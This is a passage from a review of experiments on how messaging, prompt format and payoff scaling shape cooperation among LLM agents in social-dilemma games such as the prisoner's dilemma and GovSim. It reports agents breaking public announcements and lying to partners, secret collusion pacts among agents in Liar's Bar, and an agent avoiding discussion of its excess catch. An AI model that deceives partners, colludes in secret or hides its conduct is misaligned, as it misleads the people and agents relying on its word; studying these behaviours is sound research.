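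Most participants knowingly played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with different chances to chat. A fourth group played against other people.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

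A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. The change came from the people, since GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games in every version. When cooperation broke down in the games without chat, the person had defected first 99.6% of the time. Cooperating with GPT-5.2 would have benefited people without chat, but many didn't find this out or chose to exploit the model.

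They learned a little from experience. Cooperation without chat was 55% in the last three games, compared with 49% overall. The advantage of a conversation before the game shrank to 29 points, which is still large.

Chatting before every round can help people repair cooperation after a defection. In a 2024 experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler with the same payoffs, human pairs cooperated 79% of the time if they chatted once and 90% if they chatted before every round. There was less to repair against GPT-5.2 because the model rarely defected first. The two experiments aren't fully comparable because Dvorak and Fehrler's program reported the wrong move, and based payment on it, 10% of the time.

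Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people who could talk to their partner cooperated no less with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The eight-point difference in the table was borderline significant, and it shrank to three points in the last three games. But no group played another person without chat, so the experiment can't show whether talking affects cooperation more with a machine than with a person.

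In the main comparison, the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster, while those who played it without chat were in Birmingham, because the researchers had run out of volunteers in Lancaster. The software and instructions were the same, and a difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap, but it could explain part of it. The two or three minutes set aside for each chat also gave people time to think. A version with chat about an unrelated topic would show how much the content of the conversation mattered.

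### Fewer attacks before anyone had read a message

Telling language models that they have a message channel can affect their behavior before any message is sent. Chupilkin had two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing for up to ten periods, without telling them how many periods there would be. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection. Any attack ended the game, so an agent could never retaliate.

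GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games per version against a copy of itself. Without communication, 52 of the 80 games ended in an attack, compared with 34 of 80 when agents could post public messages. Chupilkin interprets this as communication reducing conflict through signalling and reciprocity.

The timing of the attacks doesn't fit that explanation. Agents wrote each message when they chose their move, and their partner could read it only in the next period. Yet 51 of the 52 attacks without communication came in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 attacks with communication. The whole difference of 18 games therefore arose before any agent had read a message.

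Writing a message can't explain the drop by itself either, because the prompt asked for one in every version to keep the format the same. When communication was off, the program didn't show the message to the other agent. The difference when it was on was that agents knew their messages would become public if the game continued.

A self-interested agent could have had a good reason to hold back in the first period if it expected messages to make later periods more peaceful, because reaching the second period would then be worth more. Alternatively, the description of a public channel may have made the models treat the prompt as a story about diplomacy. If they were responding to the wording in this way, the effect should appear even if no useful message arrives.

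To separate these explanations, a designer could tell agents that the public channel will carry only random words. The prompt would still mention a channel, but agents would have no reason to expect it to prevent attacks. A second version could let them exchange messages before their first move, which would show whether reading a message reduces attacks further.

The effect also varied by model. The share of games ending in an attack fell by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 40 for Gemini, but only 5 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet never attacked in either version, so talking could not lower its rate. A designer who tested only GPT-5 or Claude would have concluded that messaging had little effect.

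Once peace had lasted into the second period, it nearly always continued to the end, whether or not the agents could exchange messages. There is therefore little evidence that messages sustained it, although the agents wrote elaborate ones. GPT-5 proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it one period ahead, and Claude praised the growing record of trust.

### When messages cost something

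None of the experiments above charged agents for sending messages. Charging them would discourage talk, but it could also make the remaining messages easier to believe.

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players will hunt hare unless one of them sends a message, and that the receiver believes it. An honest sender raises its payoff from 1 to 5, so it will accept a deduction of up to 4 points for sending the message. A sender that secretly plans to hunt hare raises its payoff only from 1 to 3, so it will accept a deduction of at most 2. If sending a message deducts 2.5 points, only an agent that means to hunt stag has a reason to send one, which answers Aumann's objection.

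In the prisoner's dilemma, no price on messages can screen out liars while letting honest agents through. A believed message raises an honest cooperator's payoff from 1 to 3 and a liar's from 1 to 5, so the liar is willing to pay more to send it. Agents would need some other reason to keep their word, such as expecting to play the same partner again.

Deducting points for sending a message creates a new problem even in the stag hunt, because each agent would rather let the other send it. If one agent gives up 2.5 points to send the message, it ends with 2.5 points and its partner with 5. Members of a group face the same problem when each would rather let somebody else punish a free rider. If both agents wait, neither sends a message and they hunt hare.

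In some sandboxes, talking uses up an agent's resources even without a separate rule for it. In *The Energy Society*, for example, a long promise uses more of an agent's energy than a short one. Agents that fall silent in such an environment may be saving energy rather than hiding their plans. To find out how this affects cooperation, a designer would need to vary how much energy messages use while keeping the rest of the game the same.

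### Required and optional talk

The one-word stag hunt required each agent to send a word, and the GovSim program called a meeting every month. When talk is optional, speaking can signal interest in cooperating, and silence can be a warning. Requiring a message removes both signals, but it also prevents a group from failing because nobody speaks first.

A meeting can also expose an agent that has caught more fish than the others. Piatti and colleagues observed that such an agent usually avoided discussing its catch instead of trying to negotiate a larger share. But the mayor's report had already revealed the catch, and the other agents often raised concerns. If messages had been optional and there had been no report, the agent could have said nothing about its catch.

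People who could chat with GPT-5.2 before each round cooperated 85% of the time, even though they sent messages in only about half of the rounds. Requiring a message every round would probably have increased cooperation only a little.

Who takes part may matter more than the chance to talk itself. Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) ran a public goods game in which only some members of a group talked. Members who generally cared about others' payoffs cooperated more even if they hadn't joined the discussion, but more self-interested members cooperated only if they had. If self-interested members are also the ones who skip an optional meeting, requiring attendance could raise cooperation where an open invitation would not.

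More discussion doesn't always make agents' choices more alike. In *Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), 24 agents each chose a number from 0 to 100 after zero to three rounds of required discussion. The number closest to two thirds of the average won a prize, and if all the agents chose the same number, they all won. With GPT-4, the choices became more alike as the number of rounds rose. With Claude 3 Sonnet, they converged after one round but spread out again after two and three. The Claude agents had discussed general strategies without agreeing on a specific number, and some chose 33 while others chose 66.

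## How messages change behaviour, and who can hear them

Talk could raise cooperation because agents make promises and keep them. Even without promises, it could give agents a shared expectation of what everyone will do. With language models, any extra text in the prompt might also change the next choice, regardless of its content. A designer who knows which explanation is right can better predict when a message channel will help. Promises help only if agents keep them, and a shared expectation may require everyone to hear the same message.

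### Promises and expectations among people

In *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1994), Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland tested whether discussion increases cooperation through promises or by making people feel part of a group. People who identify with their group should care how much their cooperation helps it, so discussion should have a larger effect when cooperating does more good. People who promise to cooperate should do so regardless of how much it helps. In an experiment with 441 female undergraduates, discussion had a similar effect however much good cooperating did, as the promise explanation predicts. The researchers also found more direct evidence that people made commitments and kept them.

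In *That Still, Small Voice*, Kerr, Garst and colleagues (1997) found that discussion increased cooperation just as much when choices were anonymous. People therefore seem to keep their word because breaking it would bother them, rather than because others would find out.

But people can also cooperate more without exchanging promises. In *Leading by Words* (Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser, 2009), one member of each group of four could write to the other three, who couldn't reply. In a ten-round public goods game without messages, contributions fell from 57% of the players' money in the first round to 19% in the last. With a single message before the first round, contributions started at 90% and were still at 83% in round nine. Sending a message every round instead of just once made no significant difference.

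Most senders proposed a specific contribution and stressed that everyone should follow it, but few made promises. Such a message gives conditional cooperators a reason to expect more from the others, and so to give more. In a single-round version, where nobody could gain by encouraging later contributions, the average contribution still rose from 6.9 to 14.6 out of 25.

*Encouraging cooperation* reports that people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma after discussing an unrelated task that required them to coordinate. But stronger promises don't always help. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2011) found that strangers cooperated less when they could publicly commit to their actions.

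### Public and private messages

Seyedin and colleagues compared four versions of their five-agent public goods game, all without a manager. Agents could send no messages, public messages only, private messages only, or both kinds. The first table shows each model's cooperation score, which counts any positive contribution as cooperation.

| Cooperation score | No messages | Public only | Private only | Both |
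|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% | 99.5% | 31.5% | 93% |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% | 95% | 77.5% | 95% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 55.5% | 15.5% | 62% |
| Average | 59% | 92% | 70% | 92% |

These scores ignore how much agents gave. The second table shows the average contribution, out of 20 tokens.

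| Tokens given | No messages | Public only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0 | 5.25 | 1.22 | 5.68 |
| Average | 5.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 |

Across all six models, public messages raised the average contribution from 5.9 to 14.5 tokens, and adding a private channel made almost no further difference.

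Private messages alone helped much less, and the 11-point rise in the models' average score came entirely from Grok. The average for the other five models fell from 70% to 69%. Gemini's score dropped by 24 points, which Seyedin and colleagues attribute to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce, but nobody could enforce the public promises either. Gemini's score had differed by 40 points between two silent runs, so this drop could easily be chance.

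The payoffs are a better reason to expect private messages to have a weaker effect. If two of the five agents agree to give all their tokens and the others give nothing, the two end with 12.8 tokens each, compared with 20 if nobody had given. Three givers would end with 19.2 each and four with 25.6, so the agreement benefits the givers only if at least four join. An agent can propose this to everyone at once in a public message, but with private messages the agents have to build the agreement one partner at a time.

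The two channels also differ in how much agents read. The printed prompt allows each agent to send one private message per round, to a single recipient. If everyone sends a message, each agent reads one on average when messages are private and four when they are public. To separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its audience, a designer could deliver every message privately to all four other agents. They would read as much as with public messages, but wouldn't know that the others had read the same thing.

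Private channels can also help some agents cooperate against the rest. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 1,869 secret messages from 31 games of Liar's Bar, a card game about bluffing. About 80% of the messages revealed the sender's hand to its partner, and 74% contained a pact not to challenge the partner's plays. A similar share named an opponent to eliminate. The pair would score very high on cooperation, although the other players would be worse off.

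### Measuring broken promises

Seyedin and colleagues looked for broken promises by comparing agents' public messages with their contributions. A program extracted any stated numbers. For vaguer messages, GPT-4o mini judged whether the agent was signalling a high, medium or low contribution, which the researchers treated as about 17.5, 11 or 3.5 tokens. They allowed some margin for error, but an agent that called for generous giving and then gave 10 tokens could still be counted as breaking a promise, even if it had not clearly made one.

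Qwen Plus broke about 19 of its 143 explicit promises (13.3%). Including vague ones, it broke 20.3% of its promises when both channels were open and 33.5% when only public messages were allowed. Even so, its average contribution rose from zero tokens without messaging to more than five with it.

These rates cover only public messages, so they can't show whether agents lie more in private. The researchers also traced some private deals in which agents traded votes for rewards. Agents fulfilled only 18% of these deals, while voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%.

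Two experiments with other models show why a high rate of broken promises is hard to interpret. In the first, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told nine models what they had supposedly announced in six single-round games, then asked what they would do. On average, the models departed from 56.6% of the announcements.

The researchers tested every possible announcement, including foolish ones. An agent that ignored its announcement and always chose the action with the highest payoff for itself would break half of the announcements in the three games with two actions, and five sixths in the three games with six actions. That is two thirds overall if all games count equally. GPT-5 mini's rate matched this at every group size, at 66.7%. Most other models' rates weren't far below that, so the announcements seem to have had little influence on them. But the models hadn't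 chosen these announcements, and might treat their own promises differently.

The second experiment, from *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let agents make their own announcements. Groups of five played for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. One of the games was the diner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which players order cheap or expensive meals and split the bill equally.

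GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in this game and Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4%, but only the Llama agents cooperated. The GPT-5.2 agents all ordered expensive meals and earned 2 points each per round. The Llama agents announced expensive meals, then ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99 of a possible 3.

Honesty can also rise without any change in cooperation. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 agents played together, they at first usually announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. Within a few rounds, they kept ordering expensive meals but announced them truthfully. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they still earned only 2 points each.

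Agents that believe others' announcements can lose badly. One Llama agent playing with four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent seemed to treat announcements as commitments, and ordered cheaply when the others said they would.

In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches followed the agent's private plan. *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern in people. Teams promised to cooperate as often as individuals did, but they chose their actions first, used their messages to support those choices and didn't keep their promises. The procedure may have encouraged this in the language models, because the prompt asked each agent to plan both its action and its announcement before hearing from anyone.

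### Small models that alternate until they talk

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) provides the best evidence that messages can work for reasons unrelated to promises or trust. It tests four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, snowdrift and harmony. In snowdrift, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In harmony, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma.

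Each game came in six framings, such as a business rivalry, a friendship or a negotiation between nations. In half of the games, the two agents exchanged one short sentence before each round. The experiment ran 100 pairs for every combination of conditions, or 19,200 pairs in total. Each pair played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end.

The researchers measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Agents switched on 63.8% of these transitions without messages and 18.9% with them. The table averages switching over all four games and shows how often each model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

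| Model | Switching, no messages | Switching, messages | Cooperation, no messages | Cooperation, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 44% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 48% | 76% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 70% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 72% | 82% |

Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched after every round. An agent that chose at random each round, with fixed odds, would switch at most half the time on average, so these agents were following a more regular pattern.

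The two agents in a pair often switched moves together, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. This makes no sense as a strategy in the harmony game, where it earns an average of 2.5 points per round and steady cooperation earns 5. Tit-for-tat cannot explain the pattern either, because two tit-for-tat players who start with the same move keep repeating it.

When agents could send messages, joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 42.2% of rounds to 72.3%, and mutual defection fell from 25.1% to 8.2%. About four fifths of the rise in individual cooperation came from Qwen and Granite, the two models that had been alternating. An agent that alternates cooperates half the time, so its cooperation rate rises sharply if it settles on cooperation. The overall increase may therefore not mean that messages built trust.

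Messages raised individual cooperation by 23 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, 18 in the stag hunt and 19 in harmony. Self-interest doesn't explain why these effects were so similar, because a self-interested agent should cooperate in harmony without messages, and in theory messages should help most in the stag hunt.

Promises are also an unlikely explanation, because the prompt told agents not to reveal their intended action, whereas the people in Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland's experiment could commit to a particular choice. The agents could still send general appeals to work together, and some may have ignored the instruction.

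The effect of messages also depended on the framing. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and significantly increased it in five. In all five, the framing described the players as friends or colleagues.

### Replacing the message with unrelated text

To find out which part of a message mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 decisions from games with messages. They kept the earlier part of each game the same and changed only the text just before the decision. In some versions they deleted the partner's message or replaced it with statements such as "The sky is blue". In others they changed who appeared to have written it.

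They then used the model's probability of choosing each action to calculate its expected rate of switching. The table shows how many percentage points each text reduced this rate by, compared with no text. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
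| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Unrelated text, such as a statement that the sky is blue, had more than half the effect of a real message on Qwen and about the same effect as a real message on Falcon. This supports the wording view, because the text contained no information about either model's partner.

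But the content did matter when the text appeared to come from the partner. All four models were then 5 to 21 points steadier after a real message than after an unrelated one. Qwen responded just as strongly to its own message when the prompt attributed it to the partner, so it seems to have reacted to an apparent partner saying something relevant rather than to what this particular partner had said.

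A second test paired the partner's last move with one of two standard messages, in which the sender promised to pursue either mutual benefit or its own score. Gemma's expected switching was 12 points higher with the selfish message than with the friendly one after the partner had cooperated, and 24 points lower after the partner had defected. All four models had lower expected switching when the message fitted the partner's last move. They were therefore using messages and past behaviour together, as we would expect if messages help agents predict each other.

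The replay is seriously limited because it covers only the latest message. Granite's switching fell by 73.5 points in the full games, but deleting the last message in the replay made almost no difference. The replayed games still contained all the earlier messages, and most agents in them had already settled down. The researchers didn't run complete games in which agents received only unrelated text, which would show how much of the fall in switching requires real messages.

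The researchers also measured the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon as they played the prisoner's dilemma, and calculated the average difference between activity after friendly messages and after selfish ones. They then removed that component of the activity each time a model chose an action, while leaving its messages alone. Removing it at one late stage of processing raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. Qwen still chose each action with high confidence, so the removal seems to have brought back alternation rather than random play. Without a matching test that removes a random component, we can't tell how much of this effect is specific to what the messages said.

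The models may have alternated because they tended to avoid repeating their last output. In the silent games, a model answered only with single letters, so this tendency would make it switch between A and B. In the games with messages, it wrote a sentence between letters, which could break the pattern. Lorè and colleagues note that such a tendency would fit their results, but they didn't test it.

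The labels could also explain part of the rise in cooperation. Action A always meant cooperate and always came first in the prompt. If messages stopped a model from alternating and it then settled on the first option, it would appear to have become cooperative. Swapping the letters in half of the games would test this.

Occasional random changes in strategy can also help cooperation. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated evolving strategies with free signals and found the most cooperation when players switched to a random strategy in about one in a thousand updates. These switches broke up groups of defectors that would otherwise have lasted.

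### Larger models

Lorè and colleagues tested no large models or models trained to reason at length, so we can't assume that those models alternate too. Most of the models in Seyedin and colleagues' silent games seem not to have. An agent that gave tokens every other round would score 50%, but five of the six models scored either below 5% or at least 97%. Grok's rise from 4.5% to 95% with public messages therefore can't be explained by Grok ceasing to alternate. Only Gemini, at 55.5%, might have been alternating.

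Wording may also affect larger models in other ways. Chupilkin's agents attacked less often before they had read any messages, so just mentioning a channel may have changed their behaviour. Seyedin and colleagues did not test a version with unrelated text, and the agents in *When Agents Lie* always made announcements, so neither experiment can separate the effect of the messages' content from the effect of extra text.

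Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland's test would also work on language models. A designer could make each contribution help the rest of the group more in one version of a game than in another, keep the giver's own loss the same, and run both versions with and without messages. If agents cooperate because they keep their promises, messages should raise contributions by about the same amount in both versions.

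## Separating the effect of the rules from the effect of the model

An ablation reruns an experiment with one feature removed and everything else unchanged. In Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game, removing the manager but keeping messages lowered Grok 3's cooperation score by only five points, which suggests that the manager added little when agents could send messages. A manager without messages might also have been enough to maintain cooperation, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

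In a crossed design, every model plays under every set of rules, so researchers can see how much scores change with the rules, how much they change with the model, and whether the effect of a rule depends on the model (an interaction). CoopEval has a crossed design because the same six models played with each added feature.

### Dividing the credit in one experiment

Seyedin and colleagues' messaging experiment is also crossed, because all six models played under all four messaging rules. The table shows how much each model's cooperation score varied across them.

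| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 100% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 99.5% | 68 |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% | 95% | 90.5 |

The same scores can also show how far apart the models were in each version.

| Messages allowed | Gap between highest and lowest model | Gap without Qwen |
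|---|---|---|
| None | 100 points | 95.5 |
| Private only | 84.5 | 68.5 |
| Public only | 44.5 | 5 |
| Both | 38 | 7 |

Messaging rules appear to have no effect on cooperation if only Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek are tested, but appear to determine it almost entirely if only Grok is tested. The results in the second table depend just as much on the choice of models, since leaving out Qwen nearly closes the gap when agents can send public messages.

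We can split each of the 24 scores into the overall average, an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the messaging rule, and a remainder. The overall average is 78.3%. Grok's average is 10.3 points below that, and the average without messages is 18.9 points below it, so the predicted score for Grok without messages is 49.1%. Its actual score was 4.5%, which leaves a remainder of −44.6 points. Summing the squares of each adjustment and of the remainder across all 24 scores shows how much of the variation goes with the model, the messaging rule, and the remainder.

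| Source of variation | Cooperation score | Tokens given |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 55% | 45% |
| Messaging rule | 18% | 35% |
| Remainder | 26% | 20% |

The model accounts for three times as much of the variation in the cooperation score as the messaging rule does, but only about 1.3 times as much of the variation in tokens given. One reason is that the cooperation score doesn't reflect changes in how much agents give, such as Claude's larger contributions with public messages. The share of variation attributed to the rules therefore depends on how researchers measure cooperation, as well as on which models and rules they include.

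The remainder contains the interaction, but it also contains chance variation. With only one average for each combination, we can't separate the two.

### When noise looks like an effect

Seyedin and colleagues did two runs without messages or a manager, and some models scored very differently in each. Gemini, for example, scored 96% in one and 55.5% in the other. The estimated effect of public messages therefore depends on which run is used as the baseline.

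| Model | Effect measured from the messaging experiment's own silent run | Effect measured from the separate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 points | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44 | 3.5 |
| Grok 3 | 90.5 | 79 |
| Qwen Plus | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Average | 32 | 29 |

The average effect hardly changes, and the effects on Grok and Qwen are large either way. But we can't tell whether public messages help Gemini a lot and DeepSeek very little, or the reverse. The evidence that messages raise cooperation is therefore stronger than the evidence about which models they help.

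The paper's appendix describes both runs as groups of one model with no manager and no communication, and it gives no reason for the disagreement. It also suggests that some conditions had fewer than the five trials stated in the main text, since it gives a range of two to five. Five groups of five agents playing 20 rounds make 500 decisions, so each decision changes the score by 0.2 points and a score of 55.5% is impossible. All 24 scores in the messaging experiment are multiples of 0.5, which is what two groups would produce.

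Two groups make 200 decisions per run. If those decisions were independent, cooperation rates in two runs of the same game would rarely differ by more than 10 percentage points. But agents in a group respond to each other, so one early defection can change the next 19 rounds for everyone. In the most extreme case, a group cooperates either always or never. If both are equally likely, two conditions with identical rules will often have very different cooperation rates.

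| Groups per condition | Chance of a difference of at least 40 points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 30 | 0.3% |

Real groups are probably less extreme than this, but the number of groups is still a better guide to reliability than the number of decisions. Researchers can also measure the noise directly by running the same condition twice, then treat the difference as the smallest effect worth discussing.

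### A change in payoffs that should do nothing

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger crossed experiment in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, and multiplied all the payoffs by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. They crossed this with five languages and four pairings of "selfish" and "cooperative" personas, and ran ten pairs of agents for each combination, or 10,000 pairs in total.

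Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game's incentives unchanged. If defecting was the best choice before, it still is. An agent that cares only about its payoffs should therefore behave the same way at every scale, as the rules view predicts.

Cooperation changed substantially with the payoff scale, often in opposite directions for different models. Most of the variation came from differences between models and from the interaction between model and scale, so an average over the five models would describe none of them well. At the smallest scales, where no payoff in the prompt was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger scales.

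The comparison between languages is less reliable. The prompts described the payoffs as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese versions told agents to maximise a reward. An agent that took this literally might have tried to maximise its penalties.

Models respond more uniformly when the incentives actually change. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, all three models cooperated more in a three-player public goods game as the multiplier rose, in both English and Vietnamese. Raising the multiplier from 1.1 to 2.9 cuts the loss on each token given from 0.63 to 0.03, though a strictly selfish agent would still give nothing in a single round at either value. The result supports a weaker version of the rules view, in which agents respond to how much they lose by cooperating.

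### The same game with a differently formatted prompt

In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much a cooperation rate depends on choices that researchers seldom examine. They used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and ran each condition 30 times. The payoffs stayed the same while they varied three parts of the prompt:

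- the agent's persona, a strategic player that wants to maximise its payoff, written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table;
- the instructions, which used neutral terms, moral terms such as "exploit", or the language of risk;
- the history of past moves, shown as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2's gap is about as large as the average gain from adding contracts in CoopEval.

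The effect was just as strong against a script that always cooperated. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the paragraph. Against this script, an agent gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so GPT-5.2 defected in essentially every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the paragraph.

In October, the same researchers published a fuller analysis, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. For each part of the prompt, the table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

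| Part of the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Instructions | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| History format | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of decisions with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list, so researchers who tested only one format would have judged it either very cooperative or mostly selfish. The format of the history mattered much less, and Gemini's 13.8-point difference between history formats was not statistically significant.

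The size of the effect also depended on the partner. Switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted partners, compared with 75 points against a copy of itself. With a copy, both agents have the new format, and each responds to the other's defections. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive against a copy. Testing a prompt on one agent against a script can therefore badly underestimate how much the prompt matters in a group.

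These results support the wording view, with two qualifications. A bullet list may emphasise maximising payoffs more than a paragraph does, so the versions may not be quite equivalent. Some changes of wording also make little difference. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" and found a difference of 0.007 in its measure of how close agents came to an efficient outcome.

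### Rerunning GovSim

Several studies have replicated experiments in GovSim, the sandbox in which five agents share a lake or another resource. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) used the fishing version to test two of Piatti and colleagues' claims: that only the largest models keep the fish stock from collapsing for all 12 months, and that agents do better when the prompt states how much everyone can take before stocks fall. Both claims held for the models they retested, with three runs per setup.

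Curvo and colleagues also reversed the story in a "trash" version, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the original. In it, agents share a house and must remove rubbish before the house becomes unlivable. The table shows how many months each group survived.

| Model | Fishing | Fishing with stated limit | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
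| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Six of the eight models that failed at fishing lasted at least 11 months with the trash. Curvo and colleagues suggest that loss aversion explains the difference: agents try harder to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain. They also note that agents discussed taking turns with the trash but never with the fish, perhaps because the text the models learned from often describes people sharing chores this way.

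A simpler explanation is that some models may have followed the same rule in both versions, taking an equal share of the total, without understanding either version. Each GPT-4o mini agent caught exactly 20 tons in the first month, an equal share of all the fish in the lake. This empties the lake, but removing an equal share of all the trash would be exactly what the house needs.

Later replications weakened the claim about size. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that a newer 14-billion-parameter model could also sustain the resource. They confirmed that the added sentence helped, but attributed most of the gain to the number in it rather than to the principle of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results and found that explicit limits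 helped older models more than newer ones. Models trained to reason also did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group. A group of one GPT-4o mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted 12 months, but a group of one GPT-4o mini agent and four GPT-4 Turbo agents lasted only 3.7 months. Groups made up entirely of DeepSeek-V3 or entirely of GPT-4 Turbo had each lasted 12 months, so those scores did not predict the difference.

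### Why the scores cannot simply be pooled

The many small experiments differ in much more than any one rule, so combining them all and comparing the average score with and without a given rule would not isolate that rule's effect.

| Experiment | Goal given to agents | Length | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seyedin and colleagues | Maximise own earnings | 20 rounds | Share of decisions with any contribution |
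| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | 15 rounds | Tokens given |
| Tewolde and colleagues, repeated games | Maximise own points | 80% chance of another round | Average payoff, rescaled |
| Han and colleagues | Minimise own penalty (in English) | 10 rounds | Share of cooperative choices |
| Yadav and colleagues | Maximise the whole system's revenue | 20 rounds | Tasks completed |

The stated goal alone can reverse a result, as it did for three of the models that Pal and colleagues tested.

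Pooling results from different experiments can confuse the effect of sanctions with the effects of other differences in design. GPT-4o contributed about 10 tokens in Seyedin and colleagues' silent game without sanctions and 13.7, over a third more, in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, where agents could join a group with sanctions. But only Seyedin and colleagues told agents to maximise their own earnings, and the experiments also used groups of different sizes, so either difference could explain the gap.

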